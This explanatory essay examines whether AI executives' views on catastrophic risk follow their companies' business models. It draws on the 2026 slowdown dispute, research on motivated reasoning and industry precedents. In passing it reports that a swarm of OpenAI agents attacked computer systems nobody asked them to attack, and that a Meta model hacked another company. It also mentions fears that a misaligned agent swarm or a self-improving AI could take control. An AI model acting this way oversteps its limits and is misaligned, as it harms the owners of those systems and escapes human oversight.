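# Business models and incentives behind AI executives' views on catastrophic risk

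## What is the dispute about executives' motives?

Leaders of the largest AI companies disagree publicly about catastrophic risk, the chance that their technology will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Concerned leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say such a catastrophe is a serious possibility. Skeptics, including Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, say it is impossible, very unlikely or too remote to guide policy now.

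Critics of executives who doubt the risk of catastrophe say that such doubt helps chip sales and companies trying to catch up with their rivals. Critics of executives who warn about the risk say that warnings bring the leading laboratories publicity, investment and favourable rules.

### The split of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. (The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time.) His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic could take some steps alone, but he also wanted a coordinated slowdown, in which an agreement or law limits the pace of all the leading developers.

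VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed with him within hours, and that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, writing that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Huang went further and told CBS News that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Only weeks earlier, Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, he had advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI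 regulation* (2026).

The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, this time proposing binding law, and OpenAI and Hassabis made their own appeals within hours. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the regulated companies, often by burdening smaller rivals.

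The camps are not as clearly divided as their names suggest. In his post, Zuckerberg objected to a remedy and gave no estimate of the danger. Huang's estimate of zero applied to 2030, and in the same interview he called concerns about AI safety legitimate. An executive can think a catastrophe is quite possible but that an agreement among rivals is a bad way to prevent it. Opposition to the slowdown is therefore only weak evidence of what someone believes about the risk, though much of the commentary that autumn treated the two as the same.

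### Doubt pays, and so do warnings

The strongest version of the charge against the skeptics is that their views serve their commercial interests. Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the industry's expansion, so a law that limits the pace of AI development could also limit Nvidia's sales. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, pointed out that one of the sharpest rebuttals to the labs came from the company that sells them their chips. A developer whose best model trails the frontier has a different reason to object, because a slowdown that applies to everyone may keep it behind. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, made that accusation against Zuckerberg, describing him as trying to keep Meta from being "stymied in catching up to competitors". Companies that release open weights publish a trained model's numerical parameters so that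 anyone can download, run and alter it. They cannot recall what they have published, which gives them a strong reason not to believe that such a model could do irreparable harm.

This account could be true even if nobody is lying. The skeptics' companies earn revenue immediately by carrying on as before, while everyone bears the loss if the skeptics are wrong.

Critics of the leaders who voice concern argue that a warning can also serve as an advertisement, because it implies that a product that might escape human control is astonishingly capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Huang has suggested that some of the talk of doom serves to drum up cybersecurity business, as Scribner (2026) noted in *Enough predictions*. Sacks objected to the rules in Amodei's plan and wrote of the costs they would impose: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Startups, in his view,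 could not. A slowdown might also save companies money, because rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly can each spend less without losing customers to one another. In September a group of plaintiffs sued over a version of this idea. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their allegation that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. The plaintiffs said that they objected to the alleged agreement among competitors, not to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

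Two of these accusations seem to conflict. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting more rules. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports Huang's claim that the people issuing warnings are "actually not asking for more laws" and want relief from existing ones. Huang is mostly wrong about Amodei, who asked governments in the September essay to require other frontier companies to accept the outside evaluators that Anthropic was taking on. But he is partly right, because Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, which presumably means some protection from antitrust law. A company could want both new rules for everyone and an exemption for itself and its largest rivals.

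Amodei expected to be accused of self-interest. He wrote that Anthropic's advocacy already "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and he argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics will read that last phrase as an admission of a commercial motive, but it could equally be an attempt to design a slowdown that companies could accept, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

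### Five ways a view and an interest can match

If executives' views on catastrophe do tend to match their companies' interests, the match could have arisen in at least five ways, and these call for different responses from listeners.

The bluntest possibility is that a statement is strategic, meaning that someone makes it for its effect on others, whether or not they believe it. For example, a chip executive might tell a television audience that the chance of disaster is zero, then say over dinner that it is one in ten. Emails that surface in a lawsuit or testimony under oath could expose the contradiction, as could a briefing for investors that conflicts with the one for lawmakers. A strategic statement can also be sincere, as when a lab chief who fears catastrophe times a warning to come just before a vote.

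Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, by weighing evidence unevenly. For example, a founder might accept a study that makes the company's model look formidable, but search the methods of one that doesn't until they find a flaw. Leaked emails would not expose this, because the founder would say the same things in private as in public. The signs are double standards of proof, and views that shift when financial interests change even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

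Selection is the process by which people who already hold a view found, join, fund or rise in companies that suit it, without anyone changing their mind. For example, an engineer who thinks open weights are reckless turns down a job at a company that releases them. Another engineer, who finds the worry silly, takes the job and runs the division ten years later. The useful evidence is what people said or wrote before they took the job, in talks, essays or letters. Selection is probably at work if people keep their views when they switch employers and a company's official position changes only when its leadership does.

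Sometimes an executive's view determines the choice of business, as in Amodei's account of Anthropic. He writes that he and his co-founders have grappled with the risks and benefits since the company's beginning, and that they sought to show that it is "possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". On this account, the founders' belief shaped the company itself, whereas selection sorts people among companies. A founder's recollection is weak evidence for this, since it comes years later from someone with a company to defend. Documents that record the view before the company existed would be much stronger evidence, and early decisions that gave up revenue for the sake of the view would be stronger still.

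The remaining possibility is that a shared cause produces both the view and the interest, while neither affects the other. The obvious candidate is a belief about how capable AI will become. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also worries that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Both the hope and the fear rest on the same high estimate of what AI will be able to do, which is also a reason to run a frontier lab. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful office tool has reason to build it into existing products and little reason to fear it.

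A made-up example shows how lab heads can be much more likely than other executives to fear catastrophe, even if their jobs have no influence on their fears. Suppose that 50 of 100 executives expect AI to become enormously powerful and 50 do not. Of the believers, 40 run frontier labs and 10 run other businesses; of the rest, 10 run frontier labs and 40 run other businesses. Suppose also that 80 percent of the believers and 20 percent of the rest fear catastrophe, whatever their job. Then 34 of the 50 lab heads (32 believers and 2 others) fear catastrophe, compared with 16 of the 50 who run other businesses. That gap of 68 percent to 32 percent looks damning, even though it comes entirely from the executives' different expectations about AI.

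Researchers can detect a shared cause by asking executives separately how capable they expect AI to become, then comparing only people who give the same answer. In the example, the gap disappears. But money may also influence the forecast, since executives whose lab needs investors have a strong incentive to expect very capable AI. If so, comparing people with equal forecasts would hide part of money's influence.

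An executive can fit several of these cases at once. Someone might found a lab out of conviction, hire people who agree, and then find that all later evidence seems to favour the company's plans.

### Whether a motive matters

Even proof that an executive holds a view because of money would not settle whether the view is correct. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. A tyre salesman has a motive to say a customer's tyres are worn, but they may well be worn.

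Huang's remarks in September contain both kinds of objection. He said that an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing societal collapse was "not grounded on science". That is an objection to the claim itself, and a listener can assess it without knowing anyone's commercial interests. It has some force, because Hinton himself had told CNN in August, as Scribner reported, that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", though a wild guess doesn't support an estimate of zero either. Huang also objected to motives. As Hong quotes him, he said that end-of-the-world claims from these particular people made "no sense to me", concluded that they must have hidden reasons, and added that he didn't know what their motives were. He inferred a hidden motive from his conviction that the warnings were unreasonable, so the inferred motive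 can't serve as a further reason to think they are.

Motives do matter when listeners have to rely on testimony they cannot check, and much of the dispute depends on such testimony. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, but outsiders cannot examine those models. The public does not have to rely on Amodei's word about the swarm attack, because METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it and published its findings.

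An executive's warning is less informative if he has a motive to give it whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an unreleased model is dangerous. A lab chief with no stake in the answer would announce danger nine times in ten if the model were dangerous and three times in ten if it were not. The announcement is three times as likely if the model is dangerous, so hearing it moves the listener's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the estimate to 25 percent. If the chief instead had such a strong reason to sound the alarm that he would do it nine times in ten either way, the announcement would leave the listener's estimate at 10 percent.

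However, the estimate does not fall below 10 percent, because a motive to warn can make a warning useless as evidence of danger but doesn't make it evidence of safety. Likewise, if a company would call its products safe whatever it knew, its assurances are not evidence of either safety or danger.

Selection can also mislead listeners, even when every executive is honest. If companies promote only people who already hold a certain view, ten executives who share it have not reached ten independent judgments.

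### An accusation that fits either side

The most common objection to explaining executives' statements by their motives is that a motive can be found for the opposite statement too. An explanation that would fit either statement equally well cannot account for why an executive made one and not the other. When Amodei warns of catastrophe, critics say he is advertising, but if he had declared Claude perfectly safe, they could have said he was protecting his sales. If Huang had warned of catastrophe, they could easily have said he was boasting about what Nvidia's chips make possible. Almost the same accusations can be made against climate scientists or nuclear engineers.

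The charge of self-interest explains executives' views only if critics name the interest, state which way it pushes those views, and specify an observation that would count against the charge. The claim that advertising revenue makes executives doubt catastrophe meets these conditions, but it has trouble explaining why leaders at Google and Meta disagree. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, yet Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's proposal and Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. A defender of the charge can answer that Google is closer to the frontier than Meta, which may be right. But then the explanation is distance from the frontier, and it needs its own test. Leaders should become more worried if their company catches up and calmer if it falls behind.

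The charge of regulatory capture can take a similar form. If the labs warn of risk to obtain favourable rules, we would expect them to lobby for rules that mainly burden smaller rivals and against rules that mainly burden themselves. A record of doing the opposite would be strong evidence against the charge.

People who defend an executive's sincerity also need to make a prediction, because "she really believes it" is consistent with almost anything she might say. Sincere belief should show up in what people wrote before they had a stake, and in costly signals, which are actions that would make a pretender lose more than they gain from pretending.

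## How strongly do financial interests bend judgement of risk?

Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have spent decades measuring how much loyalty and money distort people's judgement. In a laboratory, they can assign people to a side at random, so that nobody picks the side they already agree with. Outside the laboratory, far more money is at stake, but companies choose their experts. When those experts disagree with independent ones, the cause may be selection or deceit as well as motivated reasoning.

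### How people reach the conclusions they want

Most later work on motivated reasoning draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it. The result feels objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. If they can't build a respectable case, they usually accept the unwelcome conclusion.

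Earlier critics of this research objected, with good reason, that smokers who doubt that smoking is dangerous may have thought it fairly safe before they started, so wishful thinking need not explain their doubt. Kunda tried to separate the two explanations by giving people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference appeared only when the heavy consumers had something serious to lose. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, or among women when the article described the risk as mild.

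In a later experiment, participants read a detailed account of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Participants whose habits the study threatened listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound overall, but they could still tell the study's stronger parts from its weaker ones.

If Kunda is right, people's wishes influence their judgement most where the evidence is thin. An engineer who wants a bridge to be safe can be proved wrong by load tests. There is no such test for whether AI will escape human control within ten years, so an executive can find respectable arguments for almost any answer, whether they want it to be yes or no.

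### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, measured the bias by staging a mock lawsuit, described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). Pairs of students received the same 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The researchers assigned one student to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. A judge had read the same pages and decided on an award of $30,560, which the students did not know. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the award and earned a reward for coming close. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees increasing every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award applied.

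Both sides had the same information and a reason to predict accurately, so any systematic gap between their predictions had to come from their roles. McAdams (1998), who reviewed experiments in law and economics, reports that in the first version, from 1993, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, a gap almost half the size of the judge's award. The two sides differed even more, by $17,709, over what settlement would be fair.

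In 1995 the researchers varied when the students learned their roles. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the case file, 72 percent settled, compared with 94 percent of those who learned them afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed only among students who had known their roles while reading. This suggests that the bias arises as people take in the evidence, when a plaintiff dwells on the skid marks and a defendant on the missing headlight. If so, that is another reason to look at what AI executives wrote before they had a company.

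The 1997 experiment tested whether listing the weaknesses in one's own case would reduce the bias. Among 26 pairs of business students who read the case and bargained without doing this, the gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. Among another 23 pairs, who were asked to list the weaknesses before predicting, the gap was $4,676, and only 4 percent failed to settle. In earlier work by the same group, warning people about the bias had no effect. Students who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. The argument between Huang and Amodei may show a similar pattern.

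These figures may well be too high, though the direction of the bias is better established than its size. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. Knowing one's role in advance again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses even favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, because the results pointed the same way and students who knew their role weighed the legal arguments in their own favour.

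### Auditors and advisers

Because students in a bargaining game might be unusually easy to sway, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts complied. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor.

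An eight-point gap is modest, but the experimenters did very little to produce it. There was no real client, no business was at stake, and the auditors never had to defend their opinions. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

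A second experiment used real money and asked for private opinions as well as public ones. Each group of four included a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser for each. After giving their public advice, the advisers confidentially estimated the company's value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to that of a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

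An adviser who had knowingly slanted the estimate for the client would have stopped at this point and collected the bonus. The advisers didn't, so Moore and colleagues concluded that they believed their own biased estimates. The advisers also had little idea how biased they were. Sellers' advisers thought their role had added $0.89 million to their estimate, and buyers' advisers thought it had taken off $0.13 million.

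The size of the financial interest made no clear difference. Advisers received a flat fee, a share of their client's gains or the hope of future business, and their private estimates were about equally biased in all three cases, even though those on a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their client. The experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of side and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The amounts were also only a few dollars, so the result doesn't show what a few billion dollars in shares would do. But it suggests that being on someone's side can be enough to bias judgement, and that an AI researcher who owns no stock in the company may lean towards its view about as much as one who does.

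Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain why professionals often fail to notice that a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, a sincere denial from an AI executive in either camp is weak evidence that money has had no influence.

### Drugs, tobacco and oil

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, pooled comparisons of drug and device studies with and without a manufacturer's sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27 percent more often and favourable overall conclusions 34 percent more often. The evidence on side effects was too sparse to say whether sponsorship mattered, so the review is better evidence that companies overstate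 benefits than that they understate harm.

This can happen without anyone lying. The sponsored studies were no worse than the others by the usual measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. But a company can test its drug against a weak competitor or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to expect will work, in which case part of the 27 percent isn't bias.

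The gap was far wider in research on passive smoking. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75. These links predicted the conclusion even after Barnes and Bero controlled for the article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed.

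94 percent of the industry's reviewers denied the harm, compared with 13 percent of the rest, while random assignment moved the auditors by only eight percentage points. The two studies measured different things, and real money over a whole career probably has more influence than an imaginary client. Still, the tobacco gap is so wide that motivated reasoning is unlikely to explain all of it. The industry could look for scientists who already doubted the harm and pay them to write. We can't tell from the reviews what the reviewers privately believed, but the companies' own files are evidence of what the companies knew. In 2006, after a long trial, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette makers had for decades publicly denied dangers they acknowledged internally.

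The oil company Exxon left a more precise record, because its scientists quantified their predictions. Company memos from the late 1970s warned that fossil fuels could bring "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists made or recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, and as a group they were at least as good as those of independent academics and governments.

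In public, Exxon conveyed something quite different. A press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), quotes Supran's list of the company's tactics, which included "exaggerating uncertainties", criticising climate models and "mythologizing global cooling". The last is especially hard to excuse because, according to a conference summary of the same work by Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023), the company's scientists had correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age.

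The Exxon study is the best evidence here of a company publicly contradicting what it knew privately, but an executive may not believe what his company knows. A chief executive could have received the projections, disliked them and persuaded himself that the modellers were alarmists, much as heavy coffee drinkers found fault with the caffeine article. Showing that he lied would require evidence of what he himself believed. Self-deception becomes a less plausible excuse the longer the company's scientists keep repeating the same finding, and it doesn't make the public statements any more accurate.

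The same comparison would be harder to make for AI. Exxon's scientists predicted global temperatures, and Supran and colleagues could check those predictions against four decades of measurements. Nobody can check a 10 percent chance of human extinction that way, so investigators would have to compare private statements with public ones instead.

### When would a company exaggerate the harm its own product does?

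The drug, tobacco and oil companies all had an interest in making their products look better or safer than they were. Their record is therefore more direct evidence for the charge against the skeptics, who are accused of playing down AI's risks, than for the charge against the concerned leaders, who are accused of exaggerating them.

Individuals can lean towards seeing more danger. In the mock lawsuit, the plaintiffs predicted a larger award, which would have benefited them. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law review article on settlement decisions, cites a finding closer to risk assessment. Psychological experts received identical facts about criminal defendants, and those who believed the prosecution had hired them rated the defendants as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence.

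But plaintiffs and prosecutors describe harm that somebody else has done. Companies often do the same, as when they warn about a competitor's product. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison was selling direct current, and his side publicised deaths caused by the alternating current that his rival George Westinghouse sold. An executive who overstates the danger of his own product is more like a defendant who exaggerates the plaintiff's injuries. He frightens customers, invites regulation and gives future plaintiffs a statement to use against him in court. Exaggerating is in his interest only if something outweighs those disadvantages.

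An AI company that warns of catastrophe should lose fewer customers than a cigarette company that warns of cancer, because its customers can't escape the danger by giving up the product. A smoker who believes that cigarettes cause cancer can protect himself by quitting. A law firm that believes AI might wipe out humanity would be no safer if it cancelled its subscription, and it would work more slowly than competitors that kept theirs.

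The warning could also hurt rivals more than it hurts the company. Suppose a company has 40 percent of a market worth $10 billion a year, which gives it $4 billion in sales. If its warnings scare off a fifth of all customers and the market shrinks to $8 billion, the company needs a 50 percent share to keep the same sales. If the warnings also bring in rules that drive out smaller competitors and raise its share to 55 percent, its sales rise to $4.4 billion. If its share reaches only 45 percent, they fall to $3.6 billion. A company that exaggerates the risk is therefore betting on the rules. If Congress rejects them and the company's share stays at 40 percent, its sales fall to $3.2 billion.

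A company might also profit from warning about its own product if it has a replacement ready to sell, as in the clearest precedent. Reckitt Benckiser, a British consumer goods company, sold Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, both as a tablet that was about to face cheap generic copies and as a dissolving film still under patent. In September 2012 it announced that it would withdraw the tablets because young children might swallow them by accident. It also asked the US Food and Drug Administration not to approve generic tablets unless they came in individual child-resistant packaging.

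The agency rejected the request in February 2013, approved generic tablets and noted how close the company's announcement was to the expected arrival of competition. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Reckitt had misrepresented the film as safer than the tablets as part of a scheme to delay generics. The company paid $50 million to settle that case without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the claim was sincere. Children had been harmed by swallowing the drug, but the dispute was over whether the tablets were more dangerous than the film.

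The Suboxone case shows that a company can have a strong commercial reason to talk up the danger of something it sells, but it only partly matches the situation of the AI companies. Reckitt warned about a product it was giving up and steered customers towards a more profitable one. A lab following its example would call older or freely downloadable models dangerous while describing its own newest model as the safe alternative. Amodei's warnings in September, however, were about the most capable models, including the ones Anthropic was still building.

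## Which ways of making money favour doubt about catastrophe?

AI companies make money in such different ways that a rule which would ruin one might barely affect another. Tobacco companies all sold cigarettes, so the same medical finding threatened all of them. To judge whether an AI company's business gives its leaders a reason to doubt catastrophe, we need to know who pays the company and which safety rule or public fear would make them pay less.

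### Why give away an expensive model?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives its competitors something that was very expensive to train. That can still be good business if the model is a complement, meaning a product that makes people want more of something else the company sells. Free petrol, for example, would make people want more cars. The software writer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that this is why technology companies often try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible.

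Zuckerberg applied similar reasoning to Meta in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter. He wrote that Meta did not sell access to models, so releasing Llama didn't cut into its revenue. He had spent years building apps under Apple's restrictions and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected outsiders to improve whatever Meta released. Meta had earlier published its server designs, and suppliers adopted them as a standard, which saved the company billions of dollars.

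Suppose a social network spends $10 billion a year running a model inside its own apps. It could keep the weights secret and make a profit of $500 million by selling access to other companies. But if it publishes the weights and outside programmers find a way to run the model for 10 percent less, it saves $1 billion, twice what it would have made by selling access.

Safety rules could hurt open release more than most strategies. If a closed model turns out to help people make pathogens, its developer can block the users, retrain the model or switch it off. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this to downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can train away its refusals. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model would end open release for every model it covered, while a closed lab would only be inconvenienced.

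Kitson (2026) explains in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but only if they pose no "systemic risk". Models that do pose such a risk must meet every requirement, whatever their licence. A company that publishes weights therefore has less paperwork if regulators agree that its model isn't very dangerous.

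In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness made AI safer. He wrote that more people could inspect an open model, and that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. He referred to catastrophe mainly as "science fiction scenarios".

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, went further than Zuckerberg. He told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) was about "creating God", and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it. Unlike Meta, Mistral has no advertising business. It uses open models to attract customers, then charges for access to its models, support and installation on clients' own computers. In October 2026 it released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. A ban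 on publishing such models would hurt Mistral much more than Meta, so Mensch's more sweeping denial is what we would expect if commercial interests influenced executives' views. But two executives are far too few to establish a pattern, and Mistral has also kept some of its models closed.

Both men could have reached their views without a financial motive. Programmers have published code for decades, and strangers have found flaws that the owners missed. It is also reasonable to fear that a few companies will control a powerful technology, and people with nothing to sell share that fear. Before starting Mistral, Mensch worked at DeepMind, where concern about advanced AI was part of the founding purpose, so he almost certainly knew the arguments. Their case for inspection is weaker than it sounds, though, because a programmer can find a mistake by reading published code, but nobody can tell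 what a model will do by reading its billions of numerical weights.

### Did Zuckerberg's view change when Meta closed its best model?

Meta's releases in 2026 make it possible to test whether publishing model weights led Zuckerberg to doubt the risk of catastrophe. If it did, his doubts should have faded once Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best models.

In April Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the model was at first even more proprietary than competitors' paid products, because only selected partners could build on it. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases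 latest model* (2026) described as small enough to run on a personal computer.

A much larger release followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, which the company had given extra safety training because its weights would be public. But three days earlier, Meta had launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would ever release them.

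Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, said the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The security reason could be a worry about misuse, but the performance reason sounds commercial, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

The commercial explanation fits the timing well. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta did not sell access to models. By October 2026 outside developers were using Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface, and subscribers to Meta's coding tool got a still stronger version. Meta's best model had become a product, though an older or smaller one could still serve as a complement. Even Muse Spark Open's licence lets "many developers", but not all, use it for free.

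Zuckerberg's view of the danger of publishing model weights changed between 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta launched a closed model eight months later.

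We would expect this if his caution followed the company's interest. But the models had also become more capable, which is a good reason for more caution. Both changes came at about the same time, since Meta began rebuilding its AI work from the ground up in the summer of 2025, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). We can't tell from the sequence which mattered more.

Zuckerberg's doubts about catastrophe changed much less. In 2016, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely, he called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, so he cannot have been defending an open-weights business then. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field would be working on over the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk.

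Zuckerberg may have had a broader business motive from the start. Lovely quotes a passage from *Genius Makers*, a history of AI by the reporter Cade Metz, about a dinner at which Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to talk Elon Musk out of his fears. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their sudden push into AI. Any large technology company could have that motive, whether or not it released its model weights.

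In August 2026, while Muse Spark was still closed, Mark Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier. Zuckerberg still wrote that he found it surprising that so many AI developers talked of doom. A month after the essay, he rejected the coordinated slowdown. He had closed his best models without becoming a concerned leader, which is good evidence that open weights were not the main source of his doubt.

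The essay also makes it harder to call Zuckerberg a plain skeptic. He expects superintelligence within a few years. He describes how an AI that improves itself on a fraction of the world's computers might end up with more effective intelligence than everyone else combined, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". This worry resembles Anthropic's, but Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei about the remedy, which for him is always to spread AI as widely as possible. He argues that trials would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

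That remedy is also Meta's product. Zuckerberg writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, while Meta builds it for everyone. He says the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Kitson contrasts a similar podcast remark with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta lets customers use the model and withholds only the weights. But those customers need Meta's permission, so Meta still has the kind of concentrated control that open weights would prevent.

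The lawyer example also works only because a trial has two evenly matched sides and a judge. If everyone could design a virus, one person could start an epidemic that everyone else would have to stop. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. For biological weapons, he would rely on controlling physical materials and developing cures faster, and he admits that few precedents show how likely an attack is. Publishing a model's weights does not put someone with two desktop computers on equal terms with a company that owns a gigawatt data centre, and he doesn't explain how wide access would create a balance despite that gap. His own account of a self-improving AI depends on some people having far more computing power than others.

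### Does advertising lead to doubt or indifference?

Advertisers paid Meta $59.36 billion for people's attention in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade. To earn that, Meta needs billions of people to keep opening its apps and needs AI that can match them with advertisements, but it doesn't need the most capable model in the world.

The rules that most threaten advertising income concern privacy, consent and children. Meta had already lost measurable revenue in Europe, where it had agreed to offer users less personalised advertisements. A law that limited the training of frontier models would barely affect advertising. If advertising were all that mattered, we would expect Meta's leaders to be indifferent to the debate about catastrophic risk. They might even welcome it, because legislators occupied with rogue superintelligence would have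 less time to regulate targeted advertising.

Meta has stronger reasons to object to a slowdown because of how it spends its advertising money. It spent $31.08 billion on data centres and other capital projects in that quarter, a little over half its advertising revenue and far more than the $17.01 billion of a year earlier. The cash left over fell from $8.55 billion to $784 million. An enforced pause would hurt Meta because it has spent so much on AI and is still trying to catch up with the leading labs. But any company that had built the same data centres would have a similar reason to object, even if it sold no advertising.

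Fear of AI could also hurt Meta directly, because it wants people to trust an assistant with their health, finances and family plans. In September, Zuckerberg wrote, as a safety argument, that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so labs have "a strong natural incentive" to build ones that do, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own agent, also called Muse, for months over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. ABC News reported that he also cited the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm.

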